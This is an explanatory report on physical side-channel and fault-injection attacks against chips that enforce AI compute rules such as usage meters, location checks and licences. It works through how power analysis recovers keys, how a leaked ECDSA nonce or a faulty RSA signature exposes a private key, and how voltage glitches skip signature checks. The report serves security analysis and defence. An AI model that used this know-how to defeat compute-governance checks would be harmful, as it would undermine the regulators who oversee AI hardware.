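# Physical fault and side-channel attacks on hardware that enforces AI compute rules

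## What a governed AI chip must protect, and from whom

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that AI runs on. The most capable models are trained in data centres full of AI accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Under some proposals, these chips would report how much they have computed, prove where they are, or stop working unless they have permission to run. A function built into AI hardware to report on or restrict its use in this way is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. The owner of a chip may want to defeat the mechanism, and can take the chip to a laboratory, measure it, disturb it and cut it open. Methods that defeat the mechanism in these ways are called physical attacks.

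Hardware attracts regulators because it is hard to hide or copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for governing compute instead of data or algorithms: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of power and equipment, a government can deny people access to advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. Some rules already use such counts. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order set its own reporting threshold until it was revoked in January 2025. But developers supply the counts themselves, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on them in the EU, the US or the UK. US export controls similarly provide no way to tell where a chip went after its sale.

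### Four mechanisms

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to close these gaps, all of which use digital signatures. Each chip signs its reports with a device key, a private key unique to that chip, and the regulator receives the matching public key in advance. If the public key validates a message, the message was signed with the device key, but the regulator has to assume that the chip did the signing.

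A regulator can use verified workload reports to learn what a chip has been doing. In the simplest version, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, collects the counts. A security module then signs them with the device key, producing an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or measurements. More ambitious versions would distinguish AI training from other work, or confirm that a developer ran a certain safety evaluation, without exposing the model. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only in cooperative clouds; nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. An owner could also split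 a training run between several data centres. Either tactic could make a genuine report misleading without a physical attack.

Verified cluster configuration deals with part of that problem. Training a frontier model takes many chips with fast links between them, so a regulator can learn little from one chip's report without knowing how many others worked with it. In one version, the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod with fast links inside and only slow ones to the outside. In the other, each chip authenticates every chip it exchanges data with and stops at a cap that only an authorised party can change. Encrypting the links would help enforce either limit, because the regulator could control who gets the decryption keys. Nvidia's H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues think the faster chip-to-chip links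 would likely need their own.

They also point out that a few compromised chips could link clusters that are supposed to be separate, passing between them the averaged gradients, the numerical updates from which a model learns. An attacker would then need to break only a handful of devices to use thousands.

Location verification relies on timing. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its device key, and the servers measure the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply over fibre that comes back within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further. An owner gains little by slowing the replies, since the regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there. Speeding them up is more useful, because if the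 regulator converts delays into distances using typical internet speeds, a private fibre line will make the chip look closer than it is, though no line can exceed the physical limit. The timing check fails if the owner can read the device key, because a second machine in a permitted country can then answer the challenges while the real chip works somewhere else.

In offline licensing, an outside authority signs a licence that permits a chip to do a stated amount of work. The licence carries a serial number and the identity number of the chip it is for. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is stored in memory that the owner should not be able to change. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the licence is not an old one. The chip then works until its meter reaches the limit, when a throttle slows or stops it until a new licence arrives.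 These checks stop an owner from forging a licence, reusing an old one or sharing one between chips, but not from altering the meter or making the chip skip the checks. One commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

### What must stay secret, and what must stay correct

The four mechanisms depend on a few assets. Protecting an asset can mean keeping its value secret (confidentiality) or preventing anyone from changing it (integrity), and a governed chip needs integrity far more than confidentiality.

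| Asset | Where it matters | Secret from the owner? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Workload reports, cluster configuration, location | Yes | Yes: it must match the key the regulator has on record |
| Signed measurements | Workload reports, cluster configuration | No | Yes |
| Usage count | Workload reports, licensing | No | Yes, including after a loss of power |
| Licence check, with the authority's public key and the chip's identity number | Licensing | No | Yes |
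| Throttle | Licensing, caps on cluster size | No | Yes |

Only the device key has to be both secret and correct. (Encrypted links would add more secret keys, since an owner who read those could connect unauthorized chips.) A licensing scheme on its own needs no secret on the chip. The authority keeps the private key, so an owner who copied the chip's entire memory still could not write a valid licence. The owner could instead defeat the scheme by replacing the stored public key with their own, resetting the count, or disabling the throttle.

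The proposals therefore call for a secure meter, which is a usage counter on the chip that the owner cannot reset or alter. They also call for a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase and that survives loss of power, which prevents an old licence from becoming valid again after a restart. Both depend on the root of trust, the small component that must behave correctly for every other security check on the chip to work.

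The regulator can trust a signed meter reading only if the meter is accurate and the device key is secret. If the meter undercounts, the chip will put a valid signature on a false number. An owner who has the device key can sign any number, however accurate the meter is.

The owner of a governed chip also has secrets to protect. Measurements that the owner may freely read can reveal a good deal to a competitor or a foreign government, and O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry that the reporting channel could leak trade secrets. The chip therefore has to protect its owner from outsiders in the usual way, and also protect some of its functions from the owner.

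### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects the user from outsiders who want to read the user's data, take over their programs or copy their designs, so the user wants the protections to work. A hardware-enabled mechanism may instead have to withstand attacks by the customer who bought the chip.

An attacker who owns the chip supplies its electricity, cooling and network connection, and can switch it off, along with any alarm that runs on the same power. The owner has long enough to try an attack thousands of times, and one with a large fleet can ruin some chips to learn how to defeat the rest. The regulator may be on another continent and see only the messages the chip sends.

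Makers of pay-television cards and game consoles have long had to defend devices against the people holding them, but their experience may not carry over to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. They want researchers to retest existing TEEs, counters and protected memories before anyone relies on them in governed AI chips, because their designers had other attackers in mind. Reports in November 2023 described GPU modification on an industrial scale, with assembly lines rebuilding consumer graphics cards for data-centre AI work.

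How hard an owner will try to attack a chip depends on the circumstances. O'Gara and colleagues describe three settings, taken from Aarne and colleagues (2024). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid detection. A cloud company that depends on its chip supplier's goodwill might fit. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but need to keep the attack hidden, like a government that plans to cheat on an AI agreement it has signed. In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. For example, a buyer who already holds smuggled chips in a country beyond the regulator's reach has little to lose if the attack is discovered.

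How much an attacker fears discovery matters as much as their budget. A seal that shows traces of tampering, backed by occasional inspections, may be enough to deter an attacker who fears exposure. If the attacker doesn't fear it, the chip has to withstand the attack or destroy its own secrets in time. How much protection is enough also depends on what attackers can buy with the resources they have.

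### Three classes of physical attack

Side-channel attacks are passive. The attacker lets the chip run normally and infers a secret from physical by-products of its computation, such as power draw, emissions, timing or memory traffic. A circuit's power draw varies slightly with the values it handles, so measurements taken while the chip computes signatures can reveal the device key. These techniques keep improving, and O'Gara and colleagues mention machine-learning methods that defeat established defences.

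Fault injection is the active counterpart to a side-channel attack. The attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it computes wrongly at a chosen moment. The disturbance is often a glitch, a brief disruption of the chip's voltage or clock, but a pulse of light or electromagnetic energy can have the same effect. For example, if a fault disrupts the chip's check of a licence's signature, the chip may accept a forged licence, however strong the signature scheme is.

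In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and works on the circuit itself. A scanning electron microscope can image the wiring, and a focused ion beam can alter a finished chip by removing or depositing material. Both tools are getting cheaper. Chip manufacturers also need ways to inspect and modify faulty chips, and attackers can use the same methods. However, finding the right spot is getting harder as features shrink, metal layers multiply and packages become more complicated.

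Side-channel attacks generally threaten the device key, and fault attacks threaten everything in the table that has to stay correct, although some fault attacks also expose keys. Invasive attacks threaten both, but they tend to mark or destroy the chip, so they suit an open attacker better than a covert one. Side-channel and fault attacks often leave the chip intact, though they may require changes to the board around it.

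Attacks also differ in whether they must be repeated in full for every chip. Stealing one device key compromises one chip. A class break is far worse for a regulator because, once developed, it works on every device of the same design with little extra effort.

### The law and the market in late 2026

Most of what the four mechanisms would need does not exist as a product. The location check is the part closest to becoming a legal requirement. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced on 15 May 2025, would require this check and is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips, above all to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the bill's approval in committee on 26 March 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add a chip-security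 section to the annual defence bill, beginning with a government assessment of possible mechanisms.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package on Thursday 3 December. Her anonymous sources said that the text had changed little and could appear within days. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

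The Chip Security Act would require less than the debate about it suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the March committee text at length. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide things beforehand. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the committee passed this version by 42 votes to 0, and it does not require location tracking or remote shutdown. After an assessment, Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms, where the 2025 version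 used "shall". On Rehman's reading, the wait for them could be about four years.

One clause that bears directly on physical attacks would have the Commerce Department write a rule requiring a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. If an attack left no trace on the chip, there would be nothing to report.

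In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

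Nvidia, however, already ships a similar system. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre operators, appeared in December 2025 as an optional tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that it estimates a GPU's location from the chip's operating data and from network delays. Nvidia told Wccftech that the result indicates the country. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though a single frontier developer may use as many for training. TechRadar's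 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance.

The service is software that runs on the customer's own servers. Nvidia describes a read-only agent on the host machine that sends operating data to Nvidia's cloud. The agent also collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with credentials on the chip, and a remote service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This full attestation works only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only the monitoring. The description does not cover how Nvidia would protect the location estimate from a dishonest operator. The service may well catch careless diversion, but its public description gives little reason to trust it against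 an owner who is prepared to attack the hardware.

Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software also cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. This is also company policy. Nvidia said in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would exploit them. Nvidia would presumably object to a throttle under a regulator's control for the same reason.

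Current chips already contain some hardware that the other mechanisms could use. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power use, which a licensing scheme could in principle adopt. But their designers meant them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest of the metering options against a determined adversary. Tamper-resistant meters for AI accelerators remain proposals, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Aarne and colleagues estimated that full implementation would take leading chip firms between eighteen months and four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough.

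## How side channels reveal a chip's secrets

The device key is the only asset on a governed chip that must stay secret from the owner. Designers can store it in memory that no program can read, but the chip's circuits still have to process the key whenever the chip signs a message, and the owner can measure what those circuits do.

### Why switching leaks

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, so the chip draws a small pulse of current. A circuit's power consumption therefore depends on how often its logic changes state and on the values it is computing, as Buček and Novotný explain in *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis With Correlation Coefficients* (2014). Registers, the small stores that hold a processor's working values, account for a significant share of this power, according to *Power Side-Channel Attacks in Negative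 Capacitance Transistor (NCFET)* (2020).

An attacker can estimate the power a step will need by counting the bits it flips. If a register holds 0110, overwriting it with 1100 flips two bits, while overwriting it with 1001 flips all four and draws more current. The same currents create electromagnetic fields, which the attacker can pick up by holding a probe over one part of the chip.

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of using such measurements. In simple power analysis, the attacker looks for visible features, such as peaks that mark the layers of a neural network. Correlation power analysis can find much fainter signals by comparing many measurements with predictions, but the attacker usually has to know what data the chip was processing.

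### Guessing a key one byte at a time

The usual example is AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, and nobody could try all 2^128 possible keys. But some steps of AES combine one byte of the key with one byte of data, and a byte has only 256 possible values. An attacker who can test each byte separately needs only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for the whole key.

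*Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) describes the method. The attacker records the chip's power draw during many encryptions, producing one recording, or trace, for each. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker calculates what the register would have held during each encryption and how many bits would have flipped. This gives a list of predicted power draws for each guess, with one prediction per trace. The attacker then computes the correlation between each list and the real measurements, a number between −1 and 1 that is close to 0 when the two are unrelated. The predictions from the correct guess are based on the flips that really happened, so they should fit the measurements best.

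The right guess stands out only after the attacker has collected enough traces. In an experiment in *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018), 20 traces were too few to separate it from the wrong guesses, but 100 made it obvious. As the number of traces grew, the wrong guesses' correlations shrank while the right one's stayed high.

### Why a weak signal needs so many measurements

Suppose the right guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measurements and the wrong guesses have none. With N traces, a wrong guess will still show some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√N in either direction. The right guess stands out only if ρ is several times larger than this. If c is the margin the attacker wants, then

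ρ ≥ c/√N, which means N ≥ c²/ρ².

The highest correlation among 255 wrong guesses will often be about three times the typical chance value, so c = 5 is a reasonable margin. A correlation of 0.1 then requires 25/0.01 = 2,500 traces, and one of 0.01 requires 25/0.0001 = 250,000. A different margin would change both numbers, but the weaker signal would still need about 100 times as many traces.

Large chips weaken the signal because many circuits switch at once. If m similar units work independently and the attacker can predict only one of them, that unit causes 1/m of the variation in the total power. The correlation between the attacker's predictions and the measured power is then at most 1/√m, so the number of traces needed grows in proportion to m. Real attacks can be harder still, because wrong guesses can also correlate with the measurements. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication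 Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports experiments on a reprogrammable chip in which wrong guesses fitted the measurements better than the right one once eight units ran in parallel. From that point, the attack could recover correct values only if it used a local electromagnetic measurement covering four units or fewer.

A better probe or a more accurate prediction raises ρ, and by the formula, doubling ρ cuts the number of traces an attacker needs to a quarter.

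### How one leaked number exposes an ECDSA key

A device key belongs to a signature scheme, such as the widely used elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA). ECDSA has a weakness that AES does not, because each signature depends on a secret besides the key.

The signer holds a private key d. Everyone knows n, a large prime number that comes with the chosen curve. To sign a message, the chip converts it to a number z with a public hash function and picks a fresh random number k, the nonce. It uses the curve to calculate another number, r, from k. Then it computes

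s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

Anyone who has the message and the signature knows z, r and s. That leaves two unknowns, k and d, in one equation, so the signature does not give away the key. But if k leaks, only d is left. Multiplying both sides by k gives sk = z + rd, and therefore

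d = (sk − z)r⁻¹ mod n.

For example, let n = 23, k = 5, r = 9, z = 4 and s = 18. Then sk − z = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The inverse of 9 modulo 23 is 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. Multiplying 17 by 18 gives 306, which leaves a remainder of 7, so d = 7. Signing with this key produces the same s. In that calculation, z + rd = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21. Multiplying 21 by 14, the inverse of 5, gives 294, which leaves a remainder of 18.

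This toy example covers only the scalar arithmetic. r is given rather than computed from an elliptic curve, and anyone could find the key by trying all 22 possibilities. In practice n usually has at least 256 bits, but the same two lines of algebra recover the key.

An attacker may need only part of the nonce. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) lists ways parts of it can leak through timing, power, electromagnetic emissions or the processor's cache. Known methods can combine a few bits from each of many signatures to find the private key d. A faulty random number generator is just as dangerous, because two different messages signed with the same nonce k give two equations in the same two unknowns, k and d.

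The nonce k changes with every signature, so an attacker cannot collect thousands of traces of the same one. But the private key stays the same, and the chip multiplies it by a new, publicly known r each time. Those are the conditions correlation analysis requires, so a designer has to protect both the nonce and the key.

### What attacks on GPUs have recovered

Side-channel attacks on GPUs can recover a cryptographic key, recover details of an AI model, or reveal what kind of work the GPU is doing, and accounts of these attacks often mix up the three results. Key recovery has the longest history. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists a 2015 attack that used physical access to an Nvidia GPU and found an AES key from 160,000 power traces. It also lists a 2019 attack that ran with an ordinary user's permissions and found a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours from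 timing alone.

Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, recovered AES keys from data-centre GPUs. BarraCUDA, an attack described in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), recovered model parameters from a small embedded GPU. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made such attacks more efficient in *Kraken*. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how one customer of a shared GPU can learn about another's work, even though Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature is supposed to isolate them in separate partitions.

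| Attack | Target | Access | Reported cost | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Talbot | AES-128 software on the Nvidia V100, A100 and H100 | Submits data for encryption and times the GPU | 1 million to 25 million timings | Cryptographic key: all 16 bytes |
| BarraCUDA | Neural network on an Nvidia Jetson Nano | Physical; known model architecture and chosen inputs | About 15 million traces over 10 days | Model details: weights and biases |
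| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Two-layer neural network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | Physical; probe next to the chip and chosen inputs | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average | Model details: all 288 weights in the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an Nvidia RTX 4090 | Antenna one metre away, behind glass | 2 million traces | Model details: partial evidence about individual weights |
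| *PAGE404* | Nvidia GPU shared between customers | Program in another partition | No measuring equipment | Workload information: which of ten programs was running, with 94% accuracy, and a language model's architecture |

Han and Talbot's attack on AES software exploits the way a GPU fetches data. The software looks up values in a table, at positions that depend on the key. The GPU's fast memory has 32 banks, and when threads need different words from the same bank, it serves them one after another. On the A100 and H100, each extra turn takes exactly two clock cycles. The attacker predicts the delay for every guess at a key byte and correlates the predictions with the measured times, as in power analysis. Han and Talbot used this leak to recover the key on the H100 after 25 million timings. A second leak, in the circuits that check whether data is already in the cache, required only 1 million,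 but they had rearranged the table to isolate it.

Han and Talbot recovered complete keys, but those keys belonged to software running on the GPU's ordinary cores. A governed chip would keep its device key in a separate security module, which this attack did not target. They also took their timings directly from the program on the GPU, without the noise that a remote attacker would face. They cite earlier work in which such noise raised the number of samples needed but did not prevent the attack.

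Predicting a chip's power use more accurately can make it easier to steal a model's weights. Horvath and colleagues modelled the combined power use of 32 threads that run together with the same weights, whereas BarraCUDA had modelled just one thread, so activity that was noise in the earlier attack became part of the signal. When they also combined three moments from each trace, they found one weight after about 10,000 traces. They attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern AI, but their device had exposed silicon and eight working processor clusters, compared with 132 in an H100.

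The attack from a distance is much further from practical use. Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a group and tried to pick the eighth from 5,106 candidates. In tests on three of the model's matrices, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept that attackers cannot yet exploit. However, the emissions clearly showed how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model had generated, which might also interest an inspector.

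Stolen weights are mostly a side issue for compute governance, because the owner of a chip often owns the models on it as well. Theft is a greater risk for companies that run their models on other people's hardware. Even if a model is hard to steal, a device key may not be safe. Lee and colleagues point out that a neural network contains far more secret data than a key of 128 or 256 bits, and that the attacker may not know how the network is built, while how standard ciphers work is public.

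An owner trying to extract a device key would have several advantages over these researchers. They could request one signature after another and leave the arithmetic units idle while the security module signs, which would remove much of the noise. They could also practise on a spare chip. In what Lee and colleagues call a profiled attack, the attacker first trains a model on traces from a device they control and then needs much less data from the real target. One such attack on AES worked across several copies of a device. The owner of a large fleet could do most of the work once and then extract each chip's key with relatively little effort, which would come close to a class break. It is unknown whether the security modules in current AI accelerators would withstand this, because the attacks in the table measured other parts of the hardware.

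### What the defences cost and leave exposed

Constant-time code takes the same path and reads the same memory addresses whatever the key is, so its running time doesn't depend on its secrets. This would close the leaks that Han and Talbot used. The program runs somewhat slower because it can't use shortcuts such as key-dependent table lookups, and developers have to check that their compiler has not reintroduced them. But the power draw still varies with the data, so correlation analysis still works.

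That variation in power use can bring the timing leak back, because processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they are using. A calculation that draws more power may therefore run more slowly. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that used these adjustments to extract secrets remotely from cryptographic software. Earlier physical attacks on ECDSA relied on flaws that constant-time versions do not have, but the attack in *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* recovers the nonce through a power leak connected with the processor's sleep function and requires little equipment.

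Masking deals with the power leak more directly by splitting each secret bit into two shares. The first share is a random bit, and the second records whether that bit differs from the secret. Each share is random on its own, so the power used to process one of them is unrelated to the secret. The chip calculates with the shares separately and picks new random bits each time.

The attacker can respond by combining two points in each trace, one for each share. If each share's signal has a correlation of ρ, the combined signal has a correlation of roughly ρ², so the number of traces needed grows as 1/ρ⁴. With the margin used above, masking raises the number of traces needed from 2,500 to 250,000 at ρ = 0.1, and from 250,000 to 2.5 billion at ρ = 0.01. Masking therefore helps most on an already noisy chip. Bottinelli and Bos (2015) note in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*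 that sophisticated attacks on protected designs often have to process many millions of traces.

Masking an entire AI accelerator would greatly increase its energy use and chip area. Lee and colleagues cite a design in which splitting data into three shares increased energy use 37.9 times. Its designers reduced this to 5.5 times, with 64% more chip area, partly by restricting the model's weights to powers of two. Masking only the signing circuit would require far less additional circuitry. Petrie (2025) estimates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a compact ECDSA circuit needs about 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so even if masking made the circuit ten times larger, it would add only about 0.0005% to the chip's transistor count.

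Masking is hard to design correctly. It needs a steady supply of random bits, and it can fail if the circuit brings related shares together. One masked neural-network accelerator leaked the sign of the numbers it was adding, and its designers needed an extra circuit to even out the power used in that step. Designers can also shuffle operations into a random order so that the attacker does not know which moments to compare. Metal shielding would stop a distant antenna, but Horvath and colleagues expect it to be much less useful against someone with unrestricted access to the chip.

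A chip can also limit how often it uses its key. If an attack needs 250,000 traces and the chip signs one report an hour, the owner would need more than 28 years to collect them. The chip would have to refuse extra requests and count every use of the key, including any at start-up, with a counter the owner cannot reset. Otherwise, the owner could collect extra traces by switching the chip on and off. A long-lived key could sign only occasional certificates for short-lived keys, which would sign the routine reports. However, a faulty or malicious program could use up the allowance and leave a legitimate chip unable to report. The limit would also do little against an attack that needs only a few traces, such as one that reads the nonce during a single signature.

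Giving each chip its own key limits the damage from a successful extraction, because an owner who extracted a shared key could impersonate any chip that used it. This requires the manufacturer to create and register a key for every chip, and the regulator to keep the list of public keys and revoke those it knows to be stolen. Separate keys do not make any one key harder to extract, and an owner who has extracted one can use the same method on the next chip.

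### Storing only public keys

Petrie proposes defending against side channels by storing no secrets on the chip. His design puts thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block generates a random number, the authority returns a licence signed for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuit. Petrie concludes that scanning and side-channel attacks would achieve nothing against this design.

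This is correct for licence checking, which needs no secret on the chip. The random number isn't secret, since the block sends it out.

Petrie also suggests adding other kinds of blocks, in case a quantum computer or an unknown mathematical weakness breaks public-key cryptography. One kind would share a 256-bit AES key with the authority, and another would share about 10,000 secret bits. These blocks bring back the side-channel problem, because an owner who read a block's secrets could write licences for it. Petrie would give every block different secrets, so that the owner would have to repeat the extraction many times on each chip.

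A chip needs a secret to prove its identity. If it contained only public information, its owner could use another computer to work out the same reply to a regulator's challenge, and the regulator, who sees only the reply, could not tell the two apart. A serial number does not help, because the owner can copy it. Workload reports, cluster checks and location checks therefore all need the device key.

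Some designs avoid storing the key by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function. This makes the key harder to read while the power is off, but the chip still has to reconstruct the key and calculate with it to sign, and both steps can leak information about the key.

Identity can also matter for licensing. In Petrie's main design, the random number isn't linked to a particular chip. If the authority wanted to license only chips in approved data centres, the owner of a smuggled chip could submit its numbers in the name of an approved one, and the licences would work on the smuggled chip. The authority could still limit how many licences it issued, but it couldn't control which chips used them. The licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe avoid this problem without relying on a secret, because each licence names the chip it is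 for.

A designer could therefore give the chip a device key for signing reports and only public keys for checking licences. An owner who extracted the device key would still be unable to forge a licence.

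## How injected faults change what a chip does

A chip that stores only public keys has no secret for a side-channel attacker to extract, but an injected fault can still make it check a licence incorrectly. If a chip signs with a private key, a fault can also make it produce a faulty signature that reveals the key.

### The timing condition

A clock divides a chip's work into steps. At each tick, registers release their values into the logic circuits, and at the next tick another set of registers stores the results. The results have to arrive in time, which requires

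register delay + logic delay + setup time ≤ clock period.

The register delay is the time before a register's new value appears at its output. The logic delay is the time the signal then takes to travel the slowest path to the next register. The setup time is how long the result must hold steady before that register can store it reliably.

Suppose a chip runs at 1 gigahertz, so its clock period is 1 nanosecond, and the three times are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 nanoseconds. They total 0.9 nanoseconds, which leaves 0.1 nanoseconds to spare. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a voltage glitch makes all three times 20% longer, they total 1.08 nanoseconds, and the next register may store an old or half-finished result. A clock glitch instead shortens the time available. If one tick comes 0.2 nanoseconds early, the chip has only 0.8 nanoseconds for work that needs 0.9.

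The voltage or clock returns to normal almost immediately, but the wrong value stays in the register and the program continues with it. The attacker has to make the glitch strong enough to cause an error without crashing the chip, and time it to hit one of the few program steps worth disturbing.

Voltage and clock glitches reach every circuit that shares the same supply or clock. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip acts more locally, inducing currents in the wiring underneath. A laser is even more precise. Its light releases electric charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can change a single stored bit, even one the chip isn't using. The laser requires exposed silicon, so the attacker usually has to grind away part of the package. Lee and colleagues list both electromagnetic pulses and lasers among the ways to flip bits inside an AI accelerator.

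### Skipped instructions, flipped bits and wrong branches

A fault model describes what a disturbance does to a program, whatever its physical cause. Three fault models cover most attacks on security checks. A program that checks the signature on a licence might store 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. The next instruction jumps to the rejection code if the stored value is 0. Otherwise the program continues and accepts the licence.

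If a fault makes the processor skip the jump instruction, the program continues into the acceptance code. If a fault flips the stored bit from 0 to 1, the program reads the wrong result and accepts the licence. A fault can also make the processor evaluate the jump's condition wrongly and take the wrong branch.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) points out that no model covers every possible fault. For instance, a designer can show that a program tolerates any single skipped instruction and still miss a fault that changes one instruction into another.

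### Faults that expose a key

Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton's attack on RSA signatures is the classic example of a fault that reveals a key. An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. A valid signature on a message m is a number s for which sᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by N. Only someone who knows the primes can find s efficiently. Many chips save time by calculating the signature separately modulo each prime and then combining the two results.

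With N = 55 = 5 × 11, e = 3 and m = 2, the correct halves of the signature are 3 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11. The only number below 55 that fits both is 18. It is a valid signature because 18³ = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2.

Now suppose a fault changes the first half from 3 to 4. The chip combines 4 and 7 into the faulty signature 29. This number is still correct modulo 11, so 29³ − 2 is divisible by 11. But it is wrong modulo 5, so 29³ − 2 is not divisible by 5. The attacker calculates the greatest common divisor

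gcd(29³ − 2, 55) = gcd(24,387, 55) = 11

and has one of the secret primes. Dividing 55 by 11 gives the other. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to factor N directly, but a computer finds the greatest common divisor almost instantly. The attacker doesn't need to control the fault precisely either, since any wrong value in one half will do.

The calculation above uses only the message and one faulty signature. The first version of the attack also needed a correct signature, according to Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*. In the example, the two signatures differ by 29 − 18 = 11.

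A chip can protect itself by checking its own signature before releasing it. Here 29³ leaves a remainder of 24 instead of 2, so the chip would withhold the signature. The attacker would then have to disturb that check too.

Faults can also expose the ECDSA keys described earlier. Some versions of ECDSA calculate the nonce k from the message and the private key. This removes the danger of a faulty random number generator, but it can make a fault attack easier because signing the same message twice uses the same nonce twice. If the owner disturbs the second signing so that r changes but k does not, the two signatures reveal the private key, as they would if two different messages were signed with the same nonce. Hommes and colleagues cite work that broke modern deterministic signature schemes in this way.

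### Faults that make a check pass

An attacker can make a chip accept a forged licence or altered software without its key, by injecting a fault that makes the chip skip the signature check. Owners of game consoles did this long before anyone proposed governed AI chips. On the Xbox 360, hackers used a very short reset signal to reset the processor only partly, which let them skip a signature check during start-up. On the Nintendo Switch, which uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, several researchers used voltage glitches to skip the instruction that hides the chip's start-up code, while others skipped the signature check itself.

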